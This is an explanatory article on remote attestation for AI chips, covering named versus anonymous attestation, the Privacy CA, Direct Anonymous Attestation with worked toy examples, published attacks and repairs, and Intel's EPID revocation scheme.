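# Anonymous and Chip-Identifying Attestation for AI Verification

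## What does a chip reveal when it attests?

An attestation is a device's signed statement about its own hardware and firmware, which a remote party can check. Security chips in personal computers gained this ability in the early 2000s, and AI accelerators in data centres now have it too. Some designs identify the exact chip, while others prove that a genuine chip signed the statement without revealing which one.

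Suppose a company rents a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing, from a cloud provider to run a secret model. Before uploading anything, the company needs to know that the GPU is genuine and runs the firmware its maker released. Any genuine GPU of that type would do. Now suppose a law or agreement entitles an inspector to check which chips exist and where they are, and she has a list of 10,000 serial numbers. Proof that a GPU is genuine is of little use to her if it doesn't identify the chip, because the provider could use a single chip to produce all 10,000 proofs.

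The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry consortium that specifies security chips for computers, describes cloud customers who do want the serial number checked, as assurance that they got "the specific physical machine they were promised". This check gives them extra assurance that the provider is honest, but they don't need the serial number to establish that the hardware is real.

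### From challenge to certificate

Attestation relies on digital signatures. A device holds a pair of matching numbers, a private key that should never leave it and a public key that anyone may have. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature is valid for that message, but cannot produce a new one. A certificate is also a signed message. For example, a chip maker can sign a statement that a certain public key belongs to a chip it made. A chip's device identity key is a private signing key that is unique to that chip and whose matching public key the maker has certified.

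The relying party, which is whoever checks the attestation and acts on it, starts the exchange by sending the chip an unpredictable random number. Without this challenge, an operator could record one good attestation, load doctored firmware, and keep replaying the recording.

The chip then measures its firmware by running it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the file changes. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the general framework of the internet's main standards body, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe measuring in stages. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system kernel, and so on upwards. Each layer has to be measured by the one beneath it, because a corrupted program could report a clean fingerprint for itself.

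The chip then signs the challenge and the measurements together and returns them with its certificate. The relying party checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. It then checks the certificate against its issuer's key, and continues up the chain until it reaches a maker's key that it already trusts. Finally, it compares the measurements with the fingerprints of approved firmware. Birkholz and colleagues assign this appraisal to a separate "verifier", which sends its verdict to the relying party, but one organisation can play both roles.

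The relying party learns the type of chip and the state of its firmware, which it asked for, but it usually also learns something that identifies the individual chip. If the chip signed with its device identity key, the public key in the certificate is unique to that chip and works as a serial number, even if the message contains no serial number. Two relying parties who compare the public keys they received can tell whether they dealt with the same chip.

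Some uses of attestation require identifying the individual device. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to allow only the laptops it owns onto its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The maker's assurance that a laptop is genuine doesn't show that the company owns it, so the company needs something specific to the device. An inspector checking chips against a list does too.

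### Proving something without showing it

An ordinary signature is tied to one public key. To hide the signer, designers use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, by the IBM cryptographer Camenisch (2007), begins with one of the simplest, Schnorr's identification protocol.

The prover has a secret number x and has published y = gˣ, where g is a public number and the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a large prime. If the prime is large enough, nobody knows a practical way to compute x from y. To prove knowledge of x, the prover picks a random number r and sends t = gʳ to the checker, who replies with a random challenge c. The prover answers with s = r − cx, and the checker accepts if gˢ × yᶜ equals t.

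Small numbers show it working. Let g be 2 and the prime 23. Powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, so exponents count only up to multiples of 11. With the secret x = 7, the public value y is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. The prover picks r = 5 and sends t = 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. The challenge is 3. The answer is 5 − 3 × 7 = −16, which is the same as 6. The checker computes 2⁶ × 13³, gets a remainder of 9, and accepts. (With numbers this small anyone could find x by trial. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long.)

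Someone who does not know x can prepare an answer for one guessed challenge, and with a challenge of k bits the guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The checker learns nothing about x because r masks it. Anyone could produce a record that looks exactly like a real exchange by choosing s and c first and calculating a matching t, so a real exchange cannot contain information about x. This argument assumes that the checker picks the challenge at random. For a checker who might not, Camenisch suggests either 10-bit challenges repeated eight times, which reduces the chance of successful cheating to 2⁻⁸⁰, or one of several more efficient constructions.

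The protocol becomes a signature when a hash replaces the live checker. The prover computes c as the hash of g, y, t and the message, and publishes s and c. Since c depends on t, the prover cannot choose c first and then compute a t to match.

Schnorr's protocol alone hides the secret but still identifies the signer, because the checker needs y. Provers can hide the signer too by combining such proofs into larger ones. A device can prove that it has a secret key and that an issuer (the party that admits devices to a group) has certified it, without revealing the key or the certificate. The result is a group signature, which proves that the signer belongs to a group without showing which member signed.

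### Four degrees of disclosure

Cryptographers call two signatures unlinkable when nobody can tell whether the same device made both. Two arrangements fall between full identification and permanent unlinkability. In one, the device derives a pseudonym from a basename, a piece of text fixed for one purpose or one checker. The pseudonym stays the same under that basename, but nobody can link it to the device's pseudonyms under other basenames. In the other, a person or body called the opener holds a key that reveals which member of the group made a signature.

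| Degree | What the relying party learns about identity | Who can trace the signature to a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Exactly which chip signed | The relying party itself |
| Pseudonymous | Whether the same chip has signed before under this basename | Nobody, unless the scheme also has an opener |
| Unlinkable but openable | Only that some chip in the group signed | The opener |
| Unlinkable for good | Only that some chip in the group signed | Nobody, while the chip's secret key stays secret |

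A degree describes what one relying party can find out about a chip, so the same GPU could in principle be named to an inspector and unlinkable to a customer.

Small design choices also change how much a chip reveals. Camenisch's *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* points out that varying how often a basename changes is enough to cover the full range from identification to anonymity. If a relying party uses a new basename each day, it can recognise a returning device within that day but not across days. *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) describes a scheme for computer security chips in which the user and the recipient agree, for each signature, whether it can be linked to other signatures. The scheme has no opener who could later identify the signer, so it offers both pseudonymity and permanent unlinkability.

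Anonymous attestation doesn't help if the chip's identity leaks by another route. All of a security chip's messages pass through the computer around it, and Camenisch notes that corrupted software on that computer can undo the anonymity by attaching an identifier to each message. The measurements can also narrow down which chip signed. If only three machines in a data centre run a certain firmware version, a signature over that version comes from one of those three.

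### The Pentium III serial number

The demand for anonymity came from consumer advocates, in a dispute over a chip that did not sign anything. In January 1999 Intel announced that its coming Pentium III processors would each carry a unique number, set at the factory, which websites could receive. Intel said this would make online commerce more secure. Websites already tracked visitors with cookies, small identifying files, but one site's cookie is meaningless to another. In *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), the American Civil Liberties Union worried that a single number readable by all sites would make it far easier to catalogue a person's movements. Gladman (1999), in *The Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number*, added that the number could undermine pseudonyms, which in some countries protect people who speak about politics.

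Intel had planned to let users switch the serial number off, but it would have come back on at every restart. On 25 January, Junkbusters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Privacy International announced a boycott. CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999) reported that Intel responded the same day by promising to leave the number off until a user turned it on. According to CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999), Junkbusters continued the boycott in February, accusing Intel of promising something only PC manufacturers could deliver. Intel answered that every PC maker would have the software to switch the number off.

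The number was also poor evidence of identity. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, compared it to a national identity card that merchants may not look at, so they must ask the customer for the number and accept whatever he says. A website received the number from software on the user's machine. Dishonest users could alter that software to report any number they liked, so only honest users would be identified everywhere. A signature fixes this because software without the private key cannot forge one.

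Schneier, a cryptographer, saw one good use for the number, tracking stolen chips, but Intel had ruled it out. Thieves were hijacking lorries full of processors, and a database of stolen chips would have destroyed the market for them. He doubted that computers were dangerous enough to be tracked individually, like handguns and cars. Proposals for compute accounting assume that AI chips are dangerous enough. Compute accounting is a checked tally of which AI chips exist, who holds them and how much computing they do.

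Intel left the number out of its next processor, Willamette, in 2000. Accounts of the reason differ. McCullagh (2000), in *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, wrote that Intel hoped to avoid another privacy campaign. The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000) reported an official denial, followed by a spokesman's admission of "an element of negativity". It also reported that Microsoft had never used the feature. Whichever mattered more, Intel had little reason to keep a number that annoyed customers and that software firms ignored.

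Intel told The Register that better technologies were coming, including those of the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, the forerunner of the Trusted Computing Group. The Alliance developed the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys and signs measurements. Each TPM has a permanent key pair, the Endorsement Key. This was potentially worse for privacy than the serial number because a user cannot fake it.

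Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2015), in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, name the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman and the security researcher Ross Anderson among those who saw the TPM as a threat to privacy. The Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection, also raised concerns in its *Working Document on Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004). It described the Pentium III as a setback from which researchers had learned. It doubted that users could keep refusing the TPM for long, because with so much industry support the chip was likely to become necessary for taking part in the information society. It also had a concern unrelated to identity, that media companies might use the chip to control what people did with music and software on their own machines.

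### The Privacy CA

Camenisch explains why giving every TPM the same private key could never work as a way to hide which one is attesting. Once somebody extracts the key from one TPM and publishes it, no relying party can tell a real TPM from a fake. Any alternative has to keep honest devices anonymous while still letting relying parties detect compromised ones.

The consortium's first remedy was an intermediary called a Privacy CA (privacy certification authority), which keeps a list of the Endorsement Keys of all valid TPMs. When a TPM needs to attest, it generates a temporary key pair, called an Attestation Identity Key, and sends the public half to the Privacy CA, using its Endorsement Key to prove that the request is its own. If that Endorsement Key is on the list, the Privacy CA certifies the temporary key. The TPM then signs with the temporary key and shows the relying party the new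 certificate, which contains no information about the Endorsement Key. If an Endorsement Key leaks, the Privacy CA removes it from the list. It can also reject an Endorsement Key that is used for suspiciously many requests, since many fake TPMs may be sharing it.

Against a relying party acting alone, this works well. A TPM that uses a fresh key for each transaction leaves nothing to link.

The Privacy CA has to certify every new temporary key. A TPM could reduce that work by using one key for months, but its signatures under that key would be linkable, so the user would be pseudonymous rather than anonymous. Unlinkable signatures require a Privacy CA that is always online yet as secure as an ordinary certification authority, which normally works offline.

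The Privacy CA can also collude with a relying party. Its records connect each temporary key to a permanent one, so a relying party that obtains them, with the CA's help or through a leak, can identify every TPM it has dealt with. In practice, the arrangement is unlinkable but openable by whoever has the records. The Article 29 Working Party worried about this concentration of data and foresaw cases in which a single third party controlled huge amounts of authentication information. An inspector might find the same records useful because they tie each temporary key to one physical chip.

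Camenisch thought the need for trust was the more serious drawback. Users had to trust the Privacy CA not to disclose their identities, and relying parties had to trust it to certify only genuine TPMs. It was also unclear who would offer such a service. Version 1.2 of the TPM specification therefore added Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), the scheme by Brickell and colleagues. DAA doesn't need a third party in each transaction and leaves no such records. The Article 29 Working Party called it an improvement, but noted that the specification kept both methods and let application developers choose between them.

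## How can a TPM prove it is genuine without saying which TPM it is?

Unlike the Privacy CA, which had to certify every new key, a DAA issuer deals with a TPM only when the TPM joins the group. The issuer checks that the TPM is genuine, then signs a secret number the TPM has chosen, without seeing the number. The TPM can then prove to any relying party that it holds a number the issuer has signed, without revealing the number or the signature.

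The issuer can be any organization that relying parties trust to admit only genuine devices. Camenisch gives the example of a company's IT department, which records the public Endorsement Keys of its new laptops and admits them to a group. The laptops' users can then access the company's network without a password that malware could steal.

Brickell and colleagues' scheme for TPM 1.2 used RSA, an older kind of public-key cryptography. TPM 2.0 uses elliptic curves, which need shorter keys. An elliptic curve has a large set of points and a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Combining f copies of a point g gives a point that can be written as gᶠ, and nobody knows a practical way to recover f from it. Schnorr's protocol therefore works on a curve much as it does with remainders.

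### Setup and joining

*One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen et al., 2017) describes two DAA schemes for TPM 2.0. The equations here come from the simpler one, without its optional features. It derives from the scheme in *A Pairing-Based DAA Scheme Further Reducing TPM Resources* (Brickell and Li, 2010), which was about five times more efficient for the TPM than an earlier design.

Everyone uses the same public points g, g₁, g₂ and h. To set up a group, the issuer picks a secret number x and publishes X = g₂ˣ, with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows x. Members and relying parties check this proof before they use the issuer's key. In the RSA version, a similar check protects privacy, because an issuer that published badly formed values might be able to link signatures.

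To join, the TPM picks a secret f and sends the issuer Q = gᶠ, with a Schnorr proof that it holds f. The issuer must check that Q comes from a real TPM and not from software imitating one. In the procedure Camenisch describes, the issuer encrypts a random number with the TPM's public Endorsement Key, so only the TPM with the matching private key can decrypt it. The TPM sends back a hash of the number together with the value to be certified.

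The issuer then picks two random numbers, u and v, and computes the point A that satisfies

Aᵘ⁺ˣ = g₁ × hᵛ × Q

Finding A requires x, so only the issuer can do it. A, u and v together form the TPM's credential, which is in effect the issuer's signature on f, although the issuer received only gᶠ. The host computer stores the credential and the TPM keeps f, so neither can sign without the other.

The TPM can't simply show this credential to relying parties, because the issuer knows which TPM received which A, and any two relying parties could compare the values they saw.

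### Signing and checking

The relying party sends a challenge and, if it wants to recognise returning devices, a basename. The TPM hashes the basename to a point on the curve, H(basename), and raises that point to its secret. The result is the pseudonym:

N = H(basename)ᶠ

The TPM and host then prove this statement together:

*The signer knows numbers f, u and v and a point A such that Aᵘ⁺ˣ = g₁ × hᵛ × gᶠ and N = H(basename)ᶠ.*

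The equation for A shows that the issuer certified f, and the equation for N shows that the pseudonym comes from the same f. If the proof covered only the credential, a device could send a new arbitrary pseudonym each time undetected.

To show that the two equations contain the same f, the TPM picks one random number r and computes the commitments gʳ and H(basename)ʳ. Hashing these commitments with the message gives a challenge c, as in Schnorr's signature. The TPM answers with s = r + cf, which must satisfy both equations and can do so only if f is the same in each.

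The host's main job is to disguise the credential. It raises A to a random power, which gives a new point A′ that even the issuer can't connect to A. It also needs the point B = A′ˣ. The host doesn't have x, but it can use the issuer's equation to compute Aˣ as g₁ × hᵛ × gᶠ divided by Aᵘ, then raise the result to the same random power to get B.

The relying party doesn't know x either, so it checks B with a pairing. A pairing is a function e that takes a point from each of two groups and satisfies e(aˣ, b) = e(a, bˣ). Since X is g₂ˣ, the relying party can confirm that B is A′ˣ by checking that e(A′, X) equals e(B, g₂). It then checks the zero-knowledge proof, confirms that the signer used the right basename, and compares N with the pseudonyms that known stolen secrets would produce.

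The message can be a temporary key that the TPM has just generated. A valid DAA signature on it shows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, so the signature replaces the Privacy CA's certificate.

| Party | What it learns or holds | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | Its secret f and the messages it agrees to sign | Nothing that matters for privacy |
| Host computer | The credential, and every pseudonym the TPM uses | The secret f |
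| Issuer | Exactly which TPM joined, and its credential | The secret f, and which later signatures come from that TPM |
| Relying party | That a TPM admitted by this issuer signed, and its pseudonym | Which TPM it was, and its credential |

Camenisch explains that a TPM is a small chip with few resources, so the designers gave it only the operations that stop a host from signing without it. They left the work of protecting privacy to the host, since a dishonest host could reveal the TPM's identity anyway. If the owner later removes the dishonest software, new signatures are anonymous again.

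### Pseudonyms in small numbers

A small example using remainders after division by 23 shows how pseudonyms work. One TPM has the secret 3, another has the secret 5, and a relying party's basename hashes to 4. The first TPM computes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. The second computes 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12. Each TPM produces its own number again whenever it returns, so the relying party recognises it.

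Another relying party has a basename that hashes to 9. For this party, the TPMs compute 9³ = 729, which leaves a remainder of 16, and 9⁵ = 59,049, which leaves a remainder of 8.

| Device secret | Pseudonym when the basename hashes to 4 | Pseudonym when it hashes to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 16 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 |

Suppose the two relying parties compare records to find out which pseudonyms come from the same TPM. One has seen 18 and 12, and the other has seen 16 and 8. With a prime this small, they can work out that 4⁸ leaves a remainder of 9, which connects the two basename hashes, 4 and 9. They then raise 18 to the same power and get 16, so 18 and 16 come from the same TPM. With primes of the size used in practice, nobody can find the exponent that connects two basename hashes. DAA's anonymity also depends on nobody being able to match the pseudonyms in some other way. This is called the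 decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, and mathematicians haven't proved it.

A signer who doesn't want its signatures linked uses a random base instead of a basename. The TPM with the secret 3 might sign once with the base 8, giving 6, and again with the base 18, giving 13. The relying party receives the pairs (8, 6) and (18, 13). No number repeats, and with numbers as large as those used in practice, the relying party couldn't tell that the same exponent produced both pairs.

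Random bases make abuse harder to detect. If thieves copy one TPM's secret into a thousand fakes, a relying party that uses a fixed basename sees the same pseudonym too often and can reject it. With random bases, it sees unrelated pseudonyms. Camenisch proposes splitting the transaction in two. The device first signs under a long-lived basename, so that a checker can count how often its pseudonym appears. If the count is reasonable, the checker issues a one-time anonymous credential. The device then uses this credential and a random base to get the service. The service provider can't build a profile of the device, but it knows that the checker has looked for copies.

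The number of pseudonyms can exceed the number of TPMs. In the RSA version, as Smyth and colleagues describe it, the TPM derives its secret from a permanent internal seed, the issuer's long-term key and a counter that the host chooses. By changing the counter, the host can get a second secret from the same TPM, which gives it a second pseudonym under every basename. The issuer is supposed to limit this. When a TPM joins, it gives the issuer a pseudonym under the issuer's own basename, so the issuer can see whether the same TPM has returned with a new secret and can refuse to certify it.

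A dishonest issuer could also certify a new secret for every signature, and then no two signatures would link. For this reason, Smyth and colleagues assume an honest issuer when testing whether links are reliable, but allow a corrupt one when testing whether signers stay anonymous. Anyone who uses pseudonyms to count devices, as an inspector might, therefore has to trust the issuer.

### When a secret gets out

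DAA is designed on the assumption that attackers will eventually extract secrets from some TPMs. Smyth and colleagues cite a hardware attack by Tarnovsky that recovered keys from a TPM's protected memory. If somebody publishes a stolen secret, relying parties add it to a list. For each new signature, they raise the base to every secret on the list and check whether any result matches the pseudonym.

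Suppose the secret 3 becomes public. A relying party whose basename hashes to 4 computes 4³ = 64, which is 18 modulo 23, and rejects any signature with the pseudonym 18. It can also detect a thief who uses a random base, because the signature includes the base. Given the pair (8, 6), the relying party computes 8³ = 512, which is 6 modulo 23, and recognises the secret.

Nobody has to run an official list of leaked secrets. Camenisch points out that if a secret becomes public along with its credential, anyone can confirm that the issuer certified that secret. He expected the list to stay short, which matters because the work of checking against it grows with its length.

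A leak also removes the anonymity of old signatures the TPM made with the leaked secret, even if its owner is honest, because the same calculation works on any signature that somebody has kept.

The list doesn't help against someone who steals a secret and keeps it private. A relying party may notice a pseudonym that appears too often, but it can't ban the device behind a suspicious signature without knowing that device's secret. Intel's EPID later made this possible.

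### Why DAA has no opener

Brickell and colleagues left out the opener that many group signature schemes provide for cases of abuse. In the talk *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, Chen (2005), one of the scheme's designers, explained that "direct" means proof without a trusted third party. An opener would have been another such party, and users would have had to rely on its discretion, much as they had to rely on the Privacy CA's.

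The designers still wanted protection against fake TPMs, and they considered the list of stolen secrets and the count of pseudonyms sufficient. Both respond to a TPM that is no longer genuine, but they can't identify the owner of a working TPM who has done something wrong. This made sense for attestation, because the relying party wanted to know whether the hardware was sound and could deal with a user's behaviour by other means, such as closing an account.

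An opener, a third party who can identify the signer, is mathematically possible. Camenisch describes an extension in which the issuer adds information to the credential, such as the user's identity. The signer encrypts that identity with the third party's public key and proves in zero knowledge that the ciphertext contains what the issuer certified. The relying party can't read the identity but knows that the third party could. This extension changes what the issuer, the host and the relying party do, but the TPM can stay as it is.

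### The shared basename

DAA was supposed to keep a signer anonymous even if the issuer and the relying party worked together. *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2008) showed that the RSA version did not. A TPM gives its issuer a pseudonym when it joins, and if the relying party uses the same basename as the issuer, the TPM gives it the same pseudonym. In the toy example, both would receive 18, and the issuer knows which TPM sent it.

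Corrupt issuers and relying parties could share a basename deliberately, but it could also happen by accident, since the protocol didn't forbid it and one organisation might well play both roles. An eavesdropper who saw both the TPM join and the later signature could then identify the signer too. The host had no practical way to notice the reuse.

In their 2015 paper, Smyth and colleagues expressed privacy as a test that software can run. An attacker controls the issuer and receives a signature from one of two honest TPMs. The scheme is private if the attacker cannot tell which one signed. ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, took 39 seconds to find an attack similar to the one the researchers had already found by hand.

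Their repair puts a 0 in front of the issuer's basename and a 1 in front of the relying party's before hashing, so the two hashes differ even when the basenames are identical. ProVerif confirmed in 26 seconds that the repaired scheme was private. Only the host's software had to change, so existing TPMs could use the repair. But ProVerif treats the cryptography as perfect, so its result rules out mistakes in how the messages fit together but not weaknesses in the mathematics.

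Signers can still lose their anonymity after the repair. Smyth and colleagues note that signers can expect privacy only if they all accept the same public values from the issuer. An issuer that gave every TPM a different public key could identify each signer by checking which key verifies the signature.

Users can also lose unlinkability by signing under the same basename for several purposes, since they can't record every basename they have seen. Smyth and colleagues recommend building basenames from information that a host can check, such as the service's address and the basename's start and end dates. The host can then refuse to sign if the address is wrong or the basename has expired.

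### Repairing TPM 2.0

The move to elliptic curves introduced new problems. Camenisch and colleagues reviewed the ones others had found in TPM 2.0, showed that the proposed fixes had drawbacks, and designed repairs that needed only small changes to existing commands.

The most serious problem was that the host could choose the point g that the TPM used in its calculations. The TPM returned gʳ and later s = r + cf. Dividing gˢ by gʳ gives g raised to the power cf, and since the host knows c, it can calculate gᶠ. The host could therefore use the TPM to raise any point to the TPM's secret, f. By feeding each result back in, the host could collect g raised to f, f², f³ and so on, which makes f much easier to find. On a 256-bit curve of the type TPMs use, security could fall from 128 bits to 85. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so the flaw could cut that work by a factor of almost nine trillion,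 though an attack would still take an enormous amount of computation.

The same flaw let a host that became corrupt identify signatures its TPM had made earlier. The host could take the random base from an old signature, have the TPM raise it to f, and compare the result with the signature's pseudonym. A match meant that its own TPM had signed. The fix has the TPM accept text instead of a point and hash the text to a point itself, so the host can't choose points with useful relationships between them.

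This would have ruled out the other main family of elliptic-curve DAA schemes, in which the TPM must use a point the issuer chooses. Camenisch and colleagues therefore redesigned how a TPM joins in that family so that it derives the point from a random number the issuer sends.

There was also an error in the published proof that a host can't forge signatures without its TPM. The proof failed because a host could ask the TPM to hash many messages with the same commitment before deciding which one to sign. An earlier proposal had the TPM add its own random number when signing. This made a valid proof possible, but the number would appear in the final signature, so a manipulated TPM could use it to leak its identity or even its secret.

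Camenisch and colleagues let the TPM and host choose the number together. The TPM picks its part first and sends the host a hash of it, so the TPM can't change that part later. The host then picks its part at random. The signature uses a combination of the two, so a manipulated TPM can't control the result.

They also divided the secret between the TPM and the host. Each holds one number, and the issuer certifies the sum. Earlier schemes protected privacy only if both the TPM and the host were honest. Dividing the secret protects privacy as long as the host is honest, even if someone has tampered with the TPM. By 2017 the Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of these changes and was reviewing the rest.

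Researchers broke and repaired several other DAA schemes in these years. Smyth and colleagues describe an attack that would let a dishonest host extract the secret from a device that runs the protocol's steps in any order the host chooses. TPMs are safe from this attack because they enforce the correct order. Any other kind of chip that uses DAA has to enforce it too.

### How far DAA was used

Every version 1.2 TPM had to support DAA. Smyth and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 million computers contained such TPMs. But users had to turn the TPM on themselves, and by another estimate only 5% of these chips, or about 25 million, had ever been turned on. Smyth and colleagues suspected that far fewer were in active use. These figures count TPMs used for any purpose, so they give only an upper limit on the use of DAA.

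The International Organization for Standardization included the RSA version of DAA and two elliptic-curve schemes in its standard for anonymous signatures. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passwordless login standards, adapted an elliptic-curve version called ECDAA.

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2022) explains that a login device such as a security key creates a separate key pair for each website to protect privacy. The website may also want proof of the device's model, but an attestation key unique to the device would let websites link its accounts. ECDAA proves the model without allowing this. However, Web Authentication, the standard browsers follow for such logins, has dropped ECDAA.

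Support for anonymous signing has become optional in personal computers too. The Trusted Computing Group sets out what a PC's TPM must be able to do in a profile, the *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0*. According to the change history in a 2025 draft, version 1.05 made several things optional, including the ECDAA algorithm, the 256-bit curve designed for pairings, and TPM2_Commit, the command that begins an anonymous signature. *tpm2_commit(1)*, the manual page for the tpm2-tools program that runs this command, lists ECDAA as the only anonymous scheme the program supports. A manufacturer can therefore sell a PC whose TPM meets the profile but cannot sign anonymously.

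## What did Intel's EPID add, and why was it withdrawn?

DAA offers little protection against someone who steals a TPM's secret and keeps it private. A relying party that uses a fixed basename can refuse a suspicious pseudonym, but it can't usefully warn others, because the same TPM has a different pseudonym under every other basename.

Brickell and Li (2007), both at Intel, proposed a remedy in *Enhanced Privacy ID*. Brickell had also helped design DAA. Their scheme, EPID, is DAA with stronger revocation. Once a device is revoked, relying parties no longer accept its signatures. An authority can revoke the device behind a particular signature without learning the device's secret or identity, and other devices' signatures stay unlinkable.

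The rest of the scheme closely follows DAA. Each device has its own private key, but a single group public key verifies every device's signatures. EPID devices sign without a host computer's help.

The 2007 version used RSA. Brickell and Li later switched to pairings in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, cutting the private key from 670 bytes to 129 and a basic signature from 2,800 bytes to 257. The smaller key matters because devices have little secure storage.

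The EPID paper explains the need for the new kind of ban with an example from film piracy. A server gives every genuine device its own key for decrypting films. A pirate extracts the EPID key from one device, uses it to get a film key, and builds the film key into copying software. The EPID key never appears in public, so DAA's list of leaked secrets can't be used to ban the device. But investigators can extract the film key from the software and look up which EPID signature the pirate used to get it. EPID lets them ban the device using only that signature.

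### The revocation lists

EPID has three shared lists, which the issuer usually manages.

| List | What an entry contains | What happens when a device signs |
|---|---|---|
| Private keys | A leaked secret | The relying party tests the secret against the new signature |
| Signatures | The base and pseudonym from one signature | The device proves that it did not make the listed signature |
| Groups | An entire group | The relying party rejects every member of the group |

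The private-key list works as it does in DAA. For each entry, the relying party performs one exponentiation (raising a number or point to a power), and the device does no extra work. The group list bans honest members along with dishonest ones, so it is for emergencies. One example would be a leak of the issuer's secret, because nobody could then tell real members from forged ones.

In the documentation for its EPID software kit, Intel tells relying parties to check the group list first, then the private keys, then the signatures. A relying party can also keep a private blacklist of pseudonyms for devices that it distrusts but lacks enough evidence against. That blacklist works only if the devices sign under a fixed basename, as in DAA.

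The 2007 design had another list, for devices that the issuer itself wanted to ban. If a device left the group, for example, the issuer could list the pseudonym the device had given it when joining, so it could ban a specific device without knowing that device's secret. The pairing version dropped this list.

### Proving that a signature is someone else's

If an entry on the signature list has the base b and the pseudonym k, a device with the secret f has to prove that bᶠ does not equal k.

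It could simply send bᶠ and let the relying party see that the two numbers differ. But the device would send the same number every time it faced that entry, so bᶠ would work as a pseudonym and link all its signatures. The device therefore picks a new random number x each time and computes three values:

U = bˣ, V = kˣ, W = Uᶠ

If the device made the listed signature, then k is bᶠ, so V and W both equal b raised to the power xf. If another device made it, V and W differ. The device sends all three values and proves that the same x produced U and V. It also proves that the exponent in W is the same f that produced the pseudonym in its new signature. Without this second proof, a banned device could avoid rejection by using another number in place of f when computing W. The relying party checks the proof and rejects the new signature if V equals W.

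The toy numbers from the TPM example can illustrate this, again using remainders after division by 23. The device with the secret 3 once signed with the base 8, which gave the pseudonym 6. Suppose the authority lists that pair. To sign, the device with the secret 5 picks x = 2. It computes U = 8² = 64, which leaves 18, V = 6² = 36, which leaves 13, and W = 18⁵, which leaves 3. V and W differ, so the device passes. Next time it picks x = 4 and sends 2, 8 and 9, none of which it sent before.

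The device with the secret 3 can't pass. With x = 2 it also gets 18 and 13, but its W is 18³, which leaves a remainder of 13 and so matches the second number. The same happens with every other x it could pick.

A banned device can detect that it is on the list by computing bᶠ itself. In Brickell and Li's scheme, the device then stops, so the relying party sees only that it broke off the exchange, and nobody learns its serial number. Its earlier signatures with random bases also stay unlinkable, unlike those of a device whose secret has leaked.

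### The cost of a long list

A device must give a separate proof for every entry, so each ban slows signing for every member of the group. In the 2007 version, each entry required about six exponentiations by the device and six by the relying party. The pairing version reduced this to three for the device and two for the relying party, and combining the proofs can save one more on each side.

In the slides *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, Brickell and Li say that a basic signature takes under 20 milliseconds and that each listed signature adds under 10. A list of 200 entries could therefore add as much as two seconds. If the device has the list in advance, it can do nearly all of this work before it knows what message to sign.

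Brickell and Li expected the revocation list to stay short. Extracting a key usually takes a physical attack on that one device, and they saw no reason other than key extraction to ban a device used for attestation. A sold or stolen computer's EPID key remains valid because the hardware is still genuine.

Intel also recommended keeping the signature list short. Before adding a signature, the issuer should check whether a secret on the private-key list already covers it. If a banned device's secret later becomes public, the issuer can move the ban to the private-key list, where it creates no extra work for the other devices.

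For revocation lists that grow anyway, Brickell and Li suggested using smaller groups. If a group has 10,000 members and the authority revokes at most 2% of them, the list never exceeds 200 entries. However, the relying party has to know which group a device belongs to, so a smaller group makes the device anonymous among fewer others. Another option is to start a new group and have every member that hasn't been revoked join it.

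These measures limit the added work, but the proof that a device isn't on the revocation list still becomes larger or slower to compute as the list grows. Jeudy and Sanders, cryptographers at the telecoms company Orange, write that billions of chips contain EPID, and they describe the same problem in versions meant to withstand quantum computers.

### Could the list be used for tracing?

Someone could test whether a certain device made an old signature by putting the signature on a revocation list, asking the device to sign something, and seeing whether it refuses. To prevent this, an EPID device carries the revocation authority's public key and ignores any list that the authority hasn't signed.

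The authority itself could still list a signature just to trace its maker, but the device would see the entry. Brickell and Li considered this an important advantage over an opener, who can trace signatures without the signer noticing. Under EPID, a device that isn't on the list can be sure that neither the issuer nor the authority is tracing it.

In the same slides, Brickell and Li propose using the list for this kind of tracing on government identity cards. When the government issues a card, the card gives the government a pseudonym made with a random base. If the holder later comes under suspicion, the government adds the pseudonym to a watch list, and the card can no longer prove that the pseudonym belongs to someone else. The card detects this, but a built-in policy determines when it notifies the holder, perhaps with a maximum delay.

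EPID therefore allows limited identification without an opener. An authority that recorded one pseudonym when a device joined can recognise the device later by listing that pseudonym. The authority can't identify signatures the device made before the listing or hide the listing from the device.

### EPID in Intel's processors

Intel used EPID in Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a processor feature that runs software in enclaves, which are areas of memory that the rest of the computer can't read. Before a company sends a password or other secret to an enclave, it needs an attestation that the enclave is running the right software on a genuine Intel processor.

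Intel later explained that when it designed SGX, it noticed a lack of services for general-purpose attestation with the TPM. It set up its own free service and chose EPID to protect users' privacy.

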